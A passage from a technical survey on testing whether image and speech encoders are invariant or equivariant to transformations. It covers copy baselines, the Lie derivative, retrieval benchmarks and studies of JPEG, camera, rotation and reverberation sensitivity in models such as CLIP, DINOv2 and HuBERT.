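The main problem with the embedding-prediction test is that a high score doesn't distinguish an invariant encoder from one whose embeddings change predictably with the transformation. If an encoder is perfectly invariant, the transformed embedding equals the original, so a probe can ignore the parameter, return the original embedding, and get a cosine similarity of 1.

A predictor can learn to ignore the transformation parameters and copy the input embedding. Garrido and colleagues inspected a linear predictor learned during training for rotation equivariance. The four columns of weights that multiplied the rotation parameters were zero, and the rest of the matrix was close to the identity.

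The remedy is to measure how well copying does. Let c be the average cosine similarity between original and transformed embeddings, which is the copy baseline, and let s be the average similarity between predicted and transformed embeddings. The corrected score is

(s − c) / (1 − c).

It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a probe that does no better than copying, and negative for one that does worse. Suppose encoder A has s = 0.985 and c = 0.98, while encoder B has s = 0.91 and c = 0.70. A scores 0.005/0.02 = 0.25, and B scores 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. A looks better on raw similarity, but its probe has accounted for only a quarter of the change. (For vectors of length 1, this is literally a quarter of the average squared distance between z and z′.)

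The copy baseline takes almost no extra computation because it is the invariance score on the same pairs. When c is very close to 1, the corrected score becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers and can vary widely from sample to sample. In that case, it is better to report s and c and say that the encoder is nearly invariant.

When embeddings are crowded together, the test needs another baseline, which is the score of a probe that ignores its input and always returns the average embedding. If the random-pair baseline is b, this probe scores about √b, or 0.89 when b is 0.80. After a severe transformation, √b may exceed c, so a trained probe should be compared with the higher of the two.

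Copying could explain why contrastive encoders did best at embedding prediction in Plachouras and colleagues' image tests, and why the scores seemed to fall as informativeness rose. SimCLR, which is trained with random colour changes, was poor at recovering the size of hue and saturation shifts. If its embeddings hardly move when colours change, the new embeddings would be easy to predict but carry little information about the shift. Plachouras and colleagues give no copy baseline, so this explanation is untested. SimCLR was competitive at recovering brightness shifts, so its embeddings do respond to brightness, but a probe can detect a change that is too small to lower the cosine much. Without c for these encoders, their high prediction scores are weak evidence of equivariance beyond the trivial kind.

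### Measuring displacement

Devillers and Lefort published a remedy in 2022. They recognised that an invariant encoder with an identity predictor was a permissible solution to their own training objective, so they measured how far the prediction moves towards its target. Writing ẑ′ for the predicted embedding, the absolute displacement is

cos(z′, ẑ′) − cos(z′, z),

and the relative displacement is

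(1 − cos(z′, z)) / (1 − cos(z′, ẑ′)).

Copying gives an absolute displacement of 0 and a relative displacement of 1. For encoder A above, the values are 0.005 and 1.33, and for encoder B they are 0.21 and 3.33. Devillers and Lefort added the relative version because the absolute displacement can be small when the original embedding is already close to the transformed one. If r is the relative displacement, the corrected score is 1 − 1/r, so each can be calculated from the other. The corrected score is easier to average because r becomes very large for any input whose prediction is nearly perfect.

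They applied these formulas to a predictor trained alongside the network, and to the output of an extra projection head. To test the embedding that users keep, one would train a new probe on the frozen encoder and apply the formulas to the probe. *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning* has a similar safeguard, dividing a measure of equivariance error by a measure of how much the augmentation moves the embeddings.

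### A learned linear map

Lenc and Vedaldi fitted a separate linear map for each setting of a transformation, such as a rotation of 45 degrees. Their method chooses a matrix A and a vector b to minimise

λR(A) + the average over images of ℓ(E(T(x)), A·E(x) + b),

where ℓ measures the prediction error, R penalises complicated matrices and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters because A is large. It has about 590,000 entries for an embedding of 768 numbers and 4.2 million for one of 2,048. In the HOG experiment, the matrix had about a million entries and there were only 1,000 training images. Ordinary least squares overfitted badly, and the best results came from allowing only five non-zero entries in each row. Rotating an image by a half-turn exactly reorders the entries of its HOG vector. The sparse method found this reordering, but least squares and ridge regression, which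 penalises large entries, did not. A fitting method can therefore miss a linear map that exists.

Lenc and Vedaldi tested whether the maps were good enough to use by inserting them into AlexNet, an early image classifier. They transformed each image, used a map to undo the effect at one layer, and passed the result to the remaining layers. AlexNet misclassified 43% of normal ImageNet photographs and 75% of upside-down ones. A map at the first convolutional layer brought the error on upside-down photographs back to 43%, and one at the fifth brought it to 51%.

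The 75% is the error without any map, a baseline much like the copy baseline. For left-right mirroring, this error was only 44%, and no map reduced it by more than a percentage point, because AlexNet was already almost invariant to mirroring. Shrinking the images raised the error to 61%, and the maps reduced it to between 45% and 50%, which contradicts Lenc and Vedaldi's claim that the network was also almost invariant to rescaling.

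From the third convolutional layer onwards, the maps with the smallest prediction error in the embedding space gave worse classification than maps fitted to the classification task itself. Predicted embeddings are therefore worth testing in the application that will use them.

Maps fitted separately for each setting may also be inconsistent with each other, even if each works on its own. One can check this by applying the map for a 30-degree rotation twice and comparing the result with the map for 60 degrees.

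### The Lie derivative

The tests so far use changes of a definite size. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use infinitesimal ones. Let T_t be a transformation of size t, such as a rotation by t degrees, and T′_t the matching change to the output. The Lie derivative transforms the input slightly, encodes it, undoes the change on the output, and measures how fast the result departs from the original output:

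ℒE(x) = d/dt [ T′_t⁻¹ E(T_t(x)) ] at t = 0.

If the encoder is exactly equivariant, undoing the change restores the original output, so the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average squared length of this derivative, divided by the number of output entries. Standard deep-learning software can compute it by automatic differentiation, without training a probe.

The formula requires T′ to be specified in advance. For a feature map, which keeps the layout of the image, T′ can be the same rotation or shift as in the input. A single embedding vector has no layout to rotate, so Gruver and colleagues' code leaves it unchanged. This makes T′ the identity, so the LEE of an ordinary embedding measures local invariance. An encoder that places hues around a circle would therefore score poorly, even though it responds to hue shifts in a perfectly regular way.

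Because the derivative obeys the chain rule, one can divide a network's equivariance error among its layers. Gruver and colleagues traced much of this error to aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid turns into false coarse detail. Shifting images by whole pixels misses aliasing entirely, so a test of small movements should include shifts by fractions of a pixel.

LEE measures only the effect of small changes, and an encoder that handles a one-degree rotation well may fail at 90 degrees. But across 410 classifiers, measures based on shifts of up to 10 pixels showed similar trends. LEE was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images, so the test data should resemble the intended use. LEE also depends on scale, since doubling every output quadruples it, so anyone comparing encoders should first scale their embeddings to a common length.

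The method needs a transformation that varies smoothly, so it suits hue and rotation but not JPEG quality, which changes in discrete steps. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts it to changes in a signal's sampling rate.

### Retrieval scores and 3DIEBench

Another way to judge a predicted embedding is to find the real image it most resembles. Garrido and colleagues built a dataset for this, 3DIEBench, from 52,472 three-dimensional models of objects in 55 classes. They rendered each object 50 times with random rotations of up to 90 degrees either way about each axis. These rotations bring hidden surfaces into view, so unlike a hue shift, they cannot be applied to a finished image. The floor's colour and the light's colour and position also vary, so that shadows do not reveal the rotation. One fifth of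 the objects are reserved for validation.

The retrieval test starts from one view of an object. The predictor receives its embedding and the rotation that leads to a target view, and outputs a predicted embedding. The test then ranks all the views of that object by their distance from the prediction. Garrido and colleagues report three scores:

- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank for the target. Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53.
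- The hit rate at k (H@k) is the share of trials in which the target is among the k nearest views.
- Prediction retrieval error (PRE) compares the pose of the nearest view with the target pose. It is 0 for the same pose, 0.5 for a difference of 90 degrees and 1 for 180 degrees.

A retrieved view in nearly the right pose earns partial credit under PRE but none under H@1. Restricting the search to views of one object avoids penalizing the predictor for retrieving a different car in the correct pose.

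With 50 candidates, random ranking gives an H@1 of 2%, an H@5 of 10% and an MRR of 0.09. *EquiCaps* (Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues, 2025) reports exactly these values for SEN and EquiMod, two methods designed to be equivariant. A predictor cannot score well by copying the starting embedding. If the embeddings are invariant, all views of an object lie at the same point and their order is random. If they are not, the copy is closest to the starting view rather than the target. The code must handle ties properly, because counting only strictly closer views would rank the target first for a fully collapsed encoder.

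Garrido and colleagues warn that the nearest neighbours found by retrieval may not reflect pose, even when the predictor handles it correctly, if pose contributes much less than other properties to the distances between embeddings. Retrieval scores also depend on the set of candidates. *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning* (2024) reports MRR against a bank of augmented images, so its values are not comparable with those from 3DIEBench.

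Retrieval and parameter prediction can seem to disagree when they are tested on different layers. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments, a probe on SEN's or EquiMod's encoder embeddings predicted rotation with an R² of about 0.5, even though retrieval was at chance. But the retrieval test used the output of the projection head, which had lost most of the pose information, and the same kind of probe reached only 0.24 there. Konstantinou and colleagues also made a harder version of the dataset, 3DIEBench-T, in which objects move as well as turn.

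### SEIS

Lin and colleagues' SEIS is a four-step method for layers whose activations form a grid over the image. It requires neither a predictor nor the transformation's parameter.

1. Arrange the activations for the original images in a matrix, with one row for each location and one column for each combination of image and channel. Do the same for the transformed images.
2. Use singular value decomposition to keep only the directions that account for 99% of the variance in each matrix.
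3. Use canonical correlation analysis to find pairs of weightings, one for the original locations and one for the transformed locations, whose outputs are as strongly correlated as possible.
4. Average over the pairs to get the two scores.

The equivariance score is the average correlation. The invariance score multiplies each correlation by the absolute cosine similarity between the two weightings before averaging. Suppose a transformation moves every activation one cell to the right. A weighting of some cells in the original then correlates perfectly with the same weighting shifted one cell right in the transformed version, so equivariance is high. Invariance is lower because the two weightings cover different cells.

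The printed formula for invariance compares the two weightings in the reduced coordinates from step 2. These coordinates are calculated separately for each matrix and may differ in number, so the weightings are not directly comparable. A new implementation should convert both weightings back to image locations before comparing them. The equivariance score is unaffected.

Lin and colleagues validated SEIS on handwritten digits by altering the activations directly, so they knew the correct answer. This is a better check than most measures get. But they applied only linear changes, so the experiment does not show how SEIS handles a regular but nonlinear response. They acknowledge that being restricted to linear relationships is a limitation.

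SEIS also cannot test the final embedding of most encoders, because pooling leaves only one location. In transformers, it uses the patch vectors and omits the CLS token. All the images in a batch should probably get the same transformation, since the analysis fits one linear relationship to the whole batch.

| Test | Map it allows | Result for a perfectly invariant encoder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
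| Parameter prediction | None required | Chance | A pass does not show that a simple map exists |
| Embedding prediction, raw cosine | Small network | 1, the best possible | Rewards copying |
| Embedding prediction, corrected | Small network | 0/0 | Unstable when embeddings barely move |
| Learned linear map | Linear, one per setting | No gain over doing nothing | Overfits easily |
| LEE | Fixed in advance | 0, the best possible | Covers only small changes |
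| Retrieval | Whatever the predictor allows | Chance | Needs many views of each object |
| SEIS equivariance | Linear | 1, the best possible | Needs a grid of locations |

### Controls

Probes should be tested on inputs that were not in their training set, and the data has to be split by original input. If one altered copy of a photograph is in the training set and another is in the test set, a large probe can partly memorise the photograph. Splitting by original input also exposes encoders like the scrambled one for coloured shapes.

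A harder test is to hold back some parameter values during training. One can train on hue shifts outside the range from 0.1 to 0.2 and test inside it to see whether the rule varies smoothly. Testing beyond the training range is harder still. Garrido and colleagues trained on rotations of up to 90 degrees and then tested on a full circle. Their predictor did fairly well with a table, but for a car it kept returning views at the largest angle it could have seen. The encoder, the predictor or both could be at fault, and their experiment does not show which.

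In the parameter-prediction test, a second probe should receive only the transformed embedding z′, because z′ alone is sometimes enough to predict the parameter. If the originals are all clean recordings, the noise level is audible in the altered copy alone, and a green sky in a photograph reveals the hue shift. The ordinary probe may then be detecting noise or odd colours, which is informativeness, so the test should measure how much adding z improves the prediction. Devillers and Lefort make a related criticism of a training method that predicts image rotations, because its output represents only the rotation, whatever the image. Transforming both copies at random and predicting the difference makes it much less useful to rely on one embedding alone. 3DIEBench does this by giving both views random poses.

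The equivalent check for embedding prediction is to shuffle the parameters between inputs and score the trained probe again. If the score barely changes, the probe is not using them.

It is best to report both linear and nonlinear probes, because they measure different things. A linear parameter probe can only add a linear function of z to a linear function of z′. This works well if the encoder represents hue as a single number, except where the numbers wrap around. If the hues lie evenly around a circle, the encoder passes the rotation test perfectly, but a linear parameter probe does no better than guessing, because finding the angle between two points requires multiplying their coordinates. When a linear probe beats a nonlinear one, that suggests a problem with the nonlinear probe. Plachouras and colleagues found that single-layer probes beat larger ones for several speech encoders on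 pitch shifts and noise. Since a larger probe can approximate a linear one, the larger probes had probably overfitted or trained badly.

Every score should be compared with chance level. If a parameter is uniform over a range of width w, always guessing the middle gives an RMSE of w/√12. This is 0.29 for hue shifts from −0.5 to 0.5, and 6.9 semitones for pitch shifts of up to an octave either way. A constant guess should in principle give an R² of 0, but this is worth checking. In Konstantinou and colleagues' tests on projection-head outputs, five training methods got a rotation R² of exactly 0.24 on both datasets, which suggests that 0.24 is chance level. The probe predicts each rotation as four numbers, one of which probably tends to be larger than the others. If the R² calculation pools all four, always guessing their averages scores well above 0. If 0.24 is chance level, the R² of about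 0.5 for SEN and EquiMod is only a third of the way from chance to perfect prediction.

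## What the tests find in pretrained image encoders

Three studies have run these tests on publicly available image encoders. Plachouras and colleagues compared supervised ResNets and ViTs with SimCLR, DINO, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and I-JEPA, which predicts the embeddings of hidden regions instead of their pixels. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders for traces of cameras and image processing. Liu and colleagues measured how far the embeddings of four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders move under nine kinds of edit. In all three studies, encoders trained to match augmented views responded relatively little to JPEG compression. The other results are harder to reconcile, partly because publicly available encoders usually differ in several ways at once.

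### Colour

Plachouras and colleagues trained probes to predict a photograph's mean hue, saturation and brightness. SimCLR did well on brightness but poorly on hue and saturation, and the pattern was the same when the probe had to recover the size of a shift. They suggest that SimCLR learned to ignore hue and saturation because its training varies both at random. This can't be the full explanation, because the training varies brightness at random too. Random greyscaling may account for the difference, since it removes hue and saturation completely from some views but leaves the pattern of light and dark, which a network needs to recognise almost anything.

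DINO was notably bad at recovering the size of a hue shift, although probes read colour properties from its embeddings fairly well. The results of these probes may partly reflect image content that suggests a colour, such as grass or sky.

*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) used images of plain coloured spheres, whose content offers no such clue, to measure how well the colour structure in eleven encoders agrees with that of human vision. The base-sized DINOv2 scored 0.58, the large SigLIP 2 scored 0.54 and the large SigLIP scored 0.48. (SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are image-text encoders similar to CLIP.) DINOv2's training includes colour jitter, which evidently did not erase colour. The ranking depends on the images, though, since on flat patches of colour the large DINOv2 scored 0.44 and the large SigLIP 0.51. The early layers of all eleven encoders already had this colour structure, and the encoders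 trained by masked reconstruction preserved it most consistently in deeper layers.

*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) reports another comparison that favours CLIP. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) compared 16 networks with human similarity judgments of 93 colours, and only CLIP models agreed with people in fine detail. This is a stricter standard than whether a probe can read colour from the representation, because a probe can identify every colour even when the encoder arranges them differently from people.

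Results also depend on the probe. For supervised ViTs, Plachouras and colleagues found that the one-layer probe's error exceeded the larger probe's by 13 points for hue, 20 for saturation and 36 for brightness. These encoders contain a good deal of colour information, but not in a linear form. Encoder size had no consistent effect. ResNet-101 generally did worse than smaller ResNets, while colour was easier to read with a linear probe in larger DINO encoders.

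The final test altered one property and measured how much worse the probe for another became. DINO's colour probes were the most stable. SimCLR's saturation probe became inaccurate when the brightness changed, but changes in saturation had little effect on its brightness probe. A saturation probe trained on SimCLR embeddings of daylight photographs might therefore fail on photographs taken at dusk. Some of the saturation probe's error may come from the images themselves, because strong brightening pushes pixels towards white and so reduces their actual saturation.

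### JPEG compression, blur and model size

Liu and colleagues compared CLIP with DINOv2, using the ViT-L/14 architecture for both. On ImageNet photographs, the average DivergenceRadius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP. Both values are small, since any two versions of a photograph with a radius of 0.084 have a cosine similarity of at least 0.986.

DINOv2's representations also moved less than CLIP's under changes in brightness and contrast, simulated fog, noise and glass blur. They moved more under the other three edits (defocus blur, elastic distortion and simulated frost). The radius for defocus blur was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP, which is surprising because only DINOv2's training augmentations include random blurring.

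The lack of a random-pair baseline might explain the difference on defocus. Suppose that unrelated images have an average cosine of 0.05 in DINOv2 and 0.50 in CLIP. The DivergenceRadius of an unrelated pair would be about 0.69 in DINOv2 and 0.50 in CLIP. Dividing by these values makes the two defocus results almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.22, and increases DINOv2's advantage on JPEG compression. These cosines are invented, but anyone with the two encoders could measure the real ones in a few minutes.

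Comparing edits within one encoder avoids the problem of the unknown baseline. Defocus blur moved DINOv2's embeddings 3.8 times as far as JPEG compression did, but moved CLIP's only 1.3 times as far. Relative to blur, compression therefore affects DINOv2 less than it affects CLIP.

Size had opposite effects in the two families. Embeddings from larger CLIP encoders generally moved more than those from smaller ones, while embeddings from the giant DINOv2, ViT-g/14, moved less than those from the large one. Plachouras and colleagues found a similar split for JPEG compression: larger ResNets were less invariant, while larger DINO models were more invariant.

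Size alone may not explain either trend. The larger CLIP transformer also uses smaller patches, 14 pixels across instead of 16, and the larger CLIP ResNet takes images of 448 pixels a side instead of 224. Both changes give the network finer detail, including compression damage. Plachouras and colleagues found that supervised ViTs with larger patches were more invariant to JPEG compression, which fits this explanation. The two DINOv2 encoders have the same patch size but were trained differently. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* that only the largest DINOv2 was trained from scratch, and the smaller ones were trained to imitate it.

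For a given encoder, edits that move the embeddings further usually cost more accuracy, as the correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 showed. The losses themselves were moderate:

| Edit | CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | DINOv2 ViT-g/14, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Simulated frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
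| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

These are accuracies on ImageNet. In zero-shot classification, CLIP picks the class whose name has the text embedding closest to the image embedding. Even within one encoder, more movement doesn't always mean a larger drop in accuracy. CLIP's embeddings moved furthest under defocus blur, but glass blur lowered its accuracy more. The columns also don't show which family is more robust, because the accuracies come from different kinds of classifier.

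### Traces that a linear probe can read

Even when compression barely changes an embedding, the embedding can still contain enough information to identify how the image was compressed. Ramos and colleagues compressed each ImageNet photograph with one of six JPEG settings, which combined a quality of 75, 85 or 95 with one of two ways of storing colour detail. They trained a linear probe to identify the setting from the embedding. Accuracy exceeded 80% for the best image-text encoders, compared with 17% for guessing. It also exceeded 80% for three levels of sharpening and for three image sizes, where guessing gives 33%. Accuracy was lower for identifying which of four interpolation methods had been used to resize an image, but it was still well above chance for the best encoders.

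The most sensitive encoder for all four was a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) trained on captions. Many supervised ConvNeXts also scored highly. The self-supervised encoders (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3) generally scored lowest.

These probe results fit with Liu and colleagues' measurements. They found that JPEG qualities of 30 to 70 moved CLIP's embeddings only slightly, and the probe test used milder compression. Compression must therefore shift the embeddings a short distance in much the same direction for every photograph, which a linear probe can easily detect.

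All the self-supervised encoders in this study learned at least partly by matching augmented views, so the results don't show that self-supervised training in general removes such traces. DINOv2 also learned to predict a teacher network's features for hidden patches, but none of these encoders relied on masked prediction alone. Plachouras and colleagues tested a masked autoencoder and found that masked encoders, like supervised ones, were less invariant to JPEG compression than contrastive ones. SimCLR was fairly robust, although its augmentations don't include JPEG compression. The researchers suggest that training with blur and colour distortion may have helped.

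Ramos and colleagues also tested whether encoders retain information about the camera. They collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera settings and trained probes to predict properties such as the manufacturer, exposure time and focal length. Photographers use different cameras for different subjects, so a probe might predict the camera from the scene. To limit this, the researchers masked the central 95% of each image and kept photographers in the training and test sets separate. Chance accuracy for the nine manufacturers is 11%. Every image-text encoder exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%, which no self-supervised encoder did. Accuracy was higher without the mask, so the scene does seem to provide some information about the camera.

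### How these traces change an image's nearest neighbours

A probe shows that a trace exists, but not that it affects anything else. Ramos and colleagues tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image by looking at the training images with the most similar embeddings. They varied which training images shared the test image's processing:

- In the "pos-same" test, only training images of the correct class have the same processing as the test image.
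- In the "neg-same" test, only training images of the wrong classes do.
- In the "all-diff" test, no training image does.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with other dogs and 0.55 with cats, and that sharing a JPEG setting adds 0.08. In the pos-same test, dogs score 0.68 and cats 0.55, so the classifier is right by a wide margin. In the neg-same test, dogs score 0.60 and cats 0.63, so the classifier mislabels the photograph as a cat. In the all-diff test, no other image shares the photograph's JPEG setting, so the scores stay at 0.60 and 0.55 and the classifier is right.

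This is why ordinary robustness tests miss the effect. They usually alter all the test images and leave the training images alone, which is the all-diff arrangement. Accuracy under all-diff was typically only slightly below the baseline, where all images are processed the same way, and random settings gave a similar result. The pos-same and neg-same tests changed accuracy much more, especially for image-text encoders and supervised ConvNeXts. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method made little difference. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected.

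Both tests build a special training set for each test image, and Ramos and colleagues call them extreme. But milder versions of this setup must be common. If an online shop gets its photographs of shoes from one supplier and of bags from another, each category could have its own compression settings. A bag photographed by the shoe supplier could then be misclassified as a shoe.

The camera test used 730 objects and scenes, each photographed twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The task was to find a photograph's partner among all the others. This was harder for every encoder when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder fell from a nearly perfect score to below 85%, and image-text encoders had the largest drops. The test doesn't isolate invisible traces, because a change of camera, unlike a change of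 JPEG setting, can visibly alter colours and sharpness.

### Augmentations or training data

DINOv2 and CLIP differ in their objective, training images and augmentations, so comparing them can't show why CLIP keeps more traces. Ramos and colleagues suspected the augmentations. They trained one image-text encoder with the usual CLIP-style recipe, which has no heavy augmentations, and another with DINOv2's colour jitter, greyscaling and blur, keeping the network, captions and photographs the same. They repeated the comparison by fine-tuning a pretrained encoder.

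The added augmentations made a probe much worse at identifying image processing and greatly reduced the effect of processing on nearest neighbours. Traces of the camera also weakened, but by a smaller amount and less consistently. The added augmentations did not include JPEG compression, so training with one set of alterations can weaken an encoder's response to another.

Ramos and colleagues add that augmentations can't be the only explanation. SigLIP trains without heavy augmentations, yet its embeddings contain less information about JPEG settings than those of some other image-text encoders.

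In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the rest of the explanation in the training data. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens have different exposure times. If traces of these camera settings help a network predict the caption or label, training encourages it to encode them.

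To test this, they recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They then varied the share of images that received their class's setting and gave the rest a random one. When every setting was random, a probe could recover almost nothing about JPEG compression from a ResNet-50 trained on the images, less than from one trained on the original ImageNet. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, the probe could recover the setting more easily, and processing interfered more with the nearest-neighbour classifier. The network also became more sensitive to resizing, camera make and aperture, which they had not linked to the classes. When the link was strong, accuracy on normal test images fell.

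They found something similar with captions. Three sets of 6.4 million captioned images had weak, natural or strong links between camera settings and topics. After CLIP-style training on the set with strong links, camera type interfered more with finding the right photograph. The probe results were less clear.

Both explanations therefore have experimental support, and they work together: the data can make a trace useful, and augmentations can make it unreliable or remove it. In Stojnić and colleagues' tests on supervised ResNet-50s, adding blur noticeably reduced sensitivity to image processing but had little effect on camera traces. Adding colour jitter, greyscaling and blur together greatly reduced both. Google trained SigLIP on a private dataset, so outsiders can't check whether weaker links in its data explain the exception.

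| Comparison | What differs besides the encoder's name |
|---|---|
| CLIP and DINOv2, both ViT-L/14 (Liu and colleagues) | Objective, data and augmentations |
| SimCLR and supervised ResNet-50 (Plachouras and colleagues) | Objective and augmentations |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 and CLIP ViT-L/14 (Liu and colleagues) | Size and patch size |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 and CLIP ResNet-50 (Liu and colleagues) | Architecture and size |
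| Image-text encoder retrained with colour augmentations (Ramos and colleagues) | Augmentations only |
| ResNet-50s trained on recompressed ImageNet (Stojnić and colleagues) | The link between class and JPEG setting only |

The fourth comparison is fairly clean. The CLIP transformer's embeddings moved less than the CLIP ResNet's under every edit and on every dataset, and the two models had the same objective and training data. But the transformer has more than twice as many parameters, and without a random-pair baseline, the difference could still partly reflect how close together each model's embeddings are overall.

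Stojnić and colleagues also found that sensitivity depends on the layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, the JPEG setting was easiest to recover from the features after the third of five blocks, then became harder to recover. When the training data strongly linked class to JPEG setting, the setting became easier to recover through the last block. This trace can be useful, since networks trained with strong links were better at telling AI-generated images from real ones in the same study.

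### Rotation and position

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated images of written characters and compared the embeddings before and after. Cosine similarity fell as the rotation angle increased in all four encoders. It fell fastest in DINOv2 and stayed higher in SigLIP and in the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures.

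The comparison pooled features differently across models, which may explain some of the gap between them. It used the CLS token for CLIP and DINOv2, a learned pooling layer for SigLIP and an average over patches for Qwen2.5-VL. It also had no random-pair baseline, and an encoder may produce similar representations for different letters when all of them are black on a white background. High similarity did not make rotation easy to recognise. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL accepted the match between a printed letter and a rotated copy only 2% of the time.

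Similarity can be expected to fall whether an encoder is equivariant or erratic. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (Lyu, Liu and Yan, 2026) used linear probes to test whether vision transformer embeddings follow the rules by which transformations combine. The embeddings largely followed them for transformations whose order doesn't matter, such as shifts of the image. For three-dimensional rotations, the match got worse as more rotations were combined.

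Lyu and colleagues attribute the last result to a theoretical limit, arguing that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do enough sequential steps to combine a long series of three-dimensional rotations. This explanation is doubtful because the encoder receives only the final image, which already shows the combined result. Turning an object also reveals surfaces that were hidden, which is a simpler reason to expect difficulty.

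Mason and colleagues tested three-dimensional rotation with a classic psychology task, in which the viewer decides whether the second of two pictures shows the same object from another angle or its mirror image. They made 20,000 pairs for each of several kinds of image, including block figures, rotated words and still-life tabletop scenes. For each layer of each encoder, they averaged the patch vectors and trained a small network to make the decision, for which chance accuracy is 50%.

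For most encoders, the middle layers did best and the final layers had lost much of the information needed for the task, so it is worth testing the middle layers before ruling out an encoder for work that depends on object orientation. DINOv3 kept more of this information in its final layers. In the hardest version, with block figures seen from unrestricted angles, only the largest DINOv3 succeeded at all, and only around layer 18. DINOv3 was trained on more images than DINOv2 and with an extra loss term, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. Supervised ViTs did worse than CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

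The masked autoencoder failed at every layer, even though masked reconstruction best preserved colour structure. Averaging the patch vectors may have put it at a disadvantage if it encodes an object's shape in the arrangement of the patches. Like the parameter-prediction test, the task doesn't require the embeddings to change by a rule. A test with a block figure turned through a full circle gives more direct evidence of equivariance. The figure's embeddings formed a smooth loop that followed the angle in layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3, but not in layer 3. A loop for one figure doesn't show that the same map works for others.

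The patch vectors of these encoders also encode where each patch is. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to predict each patch's horizontal and vertical position from its vector. They used microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere, so that the content would give few clues to position. R² was 0.97 for DINOv3, 0.86 for the small DINOv2 and 0.79 for a masked autoencoder, but only 0.12 for CLIP and 0.07 for a supervised ViT. For DINOv3 and DINOv2, R² was about as high on pure noise.

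If patch vectors were exactly equivariant to shifts, moving an object would move its vectors across the grid without changing them. In DINOv3, however, part of each vector depends on the patch's position in the image. This does little harm in ordinary photographs, where the sky is usually at the top. But when Pawlowsky and colleagues trained classifiers on a few hand-labelled spots in images of battery materials, the classifiers that used DINOv2's features missed some materials near the centre or bottom of the image.

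## What the tests find in pretrained speech and music encoders

Most speech software should ignore reverberation and background noise, but whether an encoder should ignore pitch and speed depends more on the task. A program that transcribes English should produce the same words for a deep voice and a high one, while a program that transcribes a melody has to report the pitch. Hmong speakers use pitch to distinguish words, so *SITA* (2026) trains encoders to keep the tone of a word while ignoring how high the speaker's voice is. Some tasks also require information about reverberation. Meise and Haeb-Umbach (2026), in *Room Impulse Response Embeddings for Speech Enhancement in Noisy and Reverberant Environments*, train embeddings to represent the room and test them by estimating its acoustic properties.

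### What each transformation does to a recording

In a room, the microphone picks up the voice and then many delayed, fading copies of it reflected from the walls. These copies smear each sound into the next and fill the gaps between syllables. Noise, by contrast, adds an unrelated signal to the unchanged voice. Its level is usually given as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB their power is equal.

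A pitch shift of k semitones multiplies every frequency by 2^(k/12) without changing the duration. Simple pitch shifters also move the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels, so a large shift sounds like a different speaker. Time stretching changes the duration and keeps the pitch.

Plachouras and colleagues stretched speech to between half and double speed and added white noise at levels from −30 to 50 dB. They label these levels as decibels relative to full scale, where 0 is the loudest level a file can hold. Most of the range makes more sense as a signal-to-noise ratio, so the code is worth checking before repeating the test.

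### Reverberation

The speech tests covered HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, Whisper, CLAP and four less familiar encoders. AudioMAE is a masked autoencoder for spectrograms, MDuo is another general audio encoder, XVector is a small supervised network for recognising speakers, and UniSpeech resembles HuBERT but also uses labelled speech. Under reverberation, AudioMAE, XVector, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper had high cosine similarities, while HuBERT, MDuo and CLAP had lower ones.

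Plachouras and colleagues say the mechanisms are unclear and offer two conjectures. The first is that CLAP may respond to reverberation because some of its training captions mention it. This is plausible and would be easy to test by retraining without those captions. The second is that AudioMAE is robust because it reconstructs fine detail, while MDuo keeps high-level features. This seems backwards, since reconstructing a reverberant recording requires information about the reverberation.

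HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are the most informative pair to compare, because the versions tested are the same size and learned from the same 960 hours of audiobooks. But wav2vec 2.0's advantage may come from its embeddings lying close together. In *Quieter Than the Room*, Kovalev and Manocha (2026) measured how far added sounds moved the embeddings of eight speech encoders. In the last layer of a large wav2vec 2.0 model, cosine distances were about 1,000 times smaller than in the other encoders, and they left it out of their summaries of embedding movement. On that scale, a change that lowers another encoder's cosine similarity to 0.80 would lower this one's to only 0.9998.

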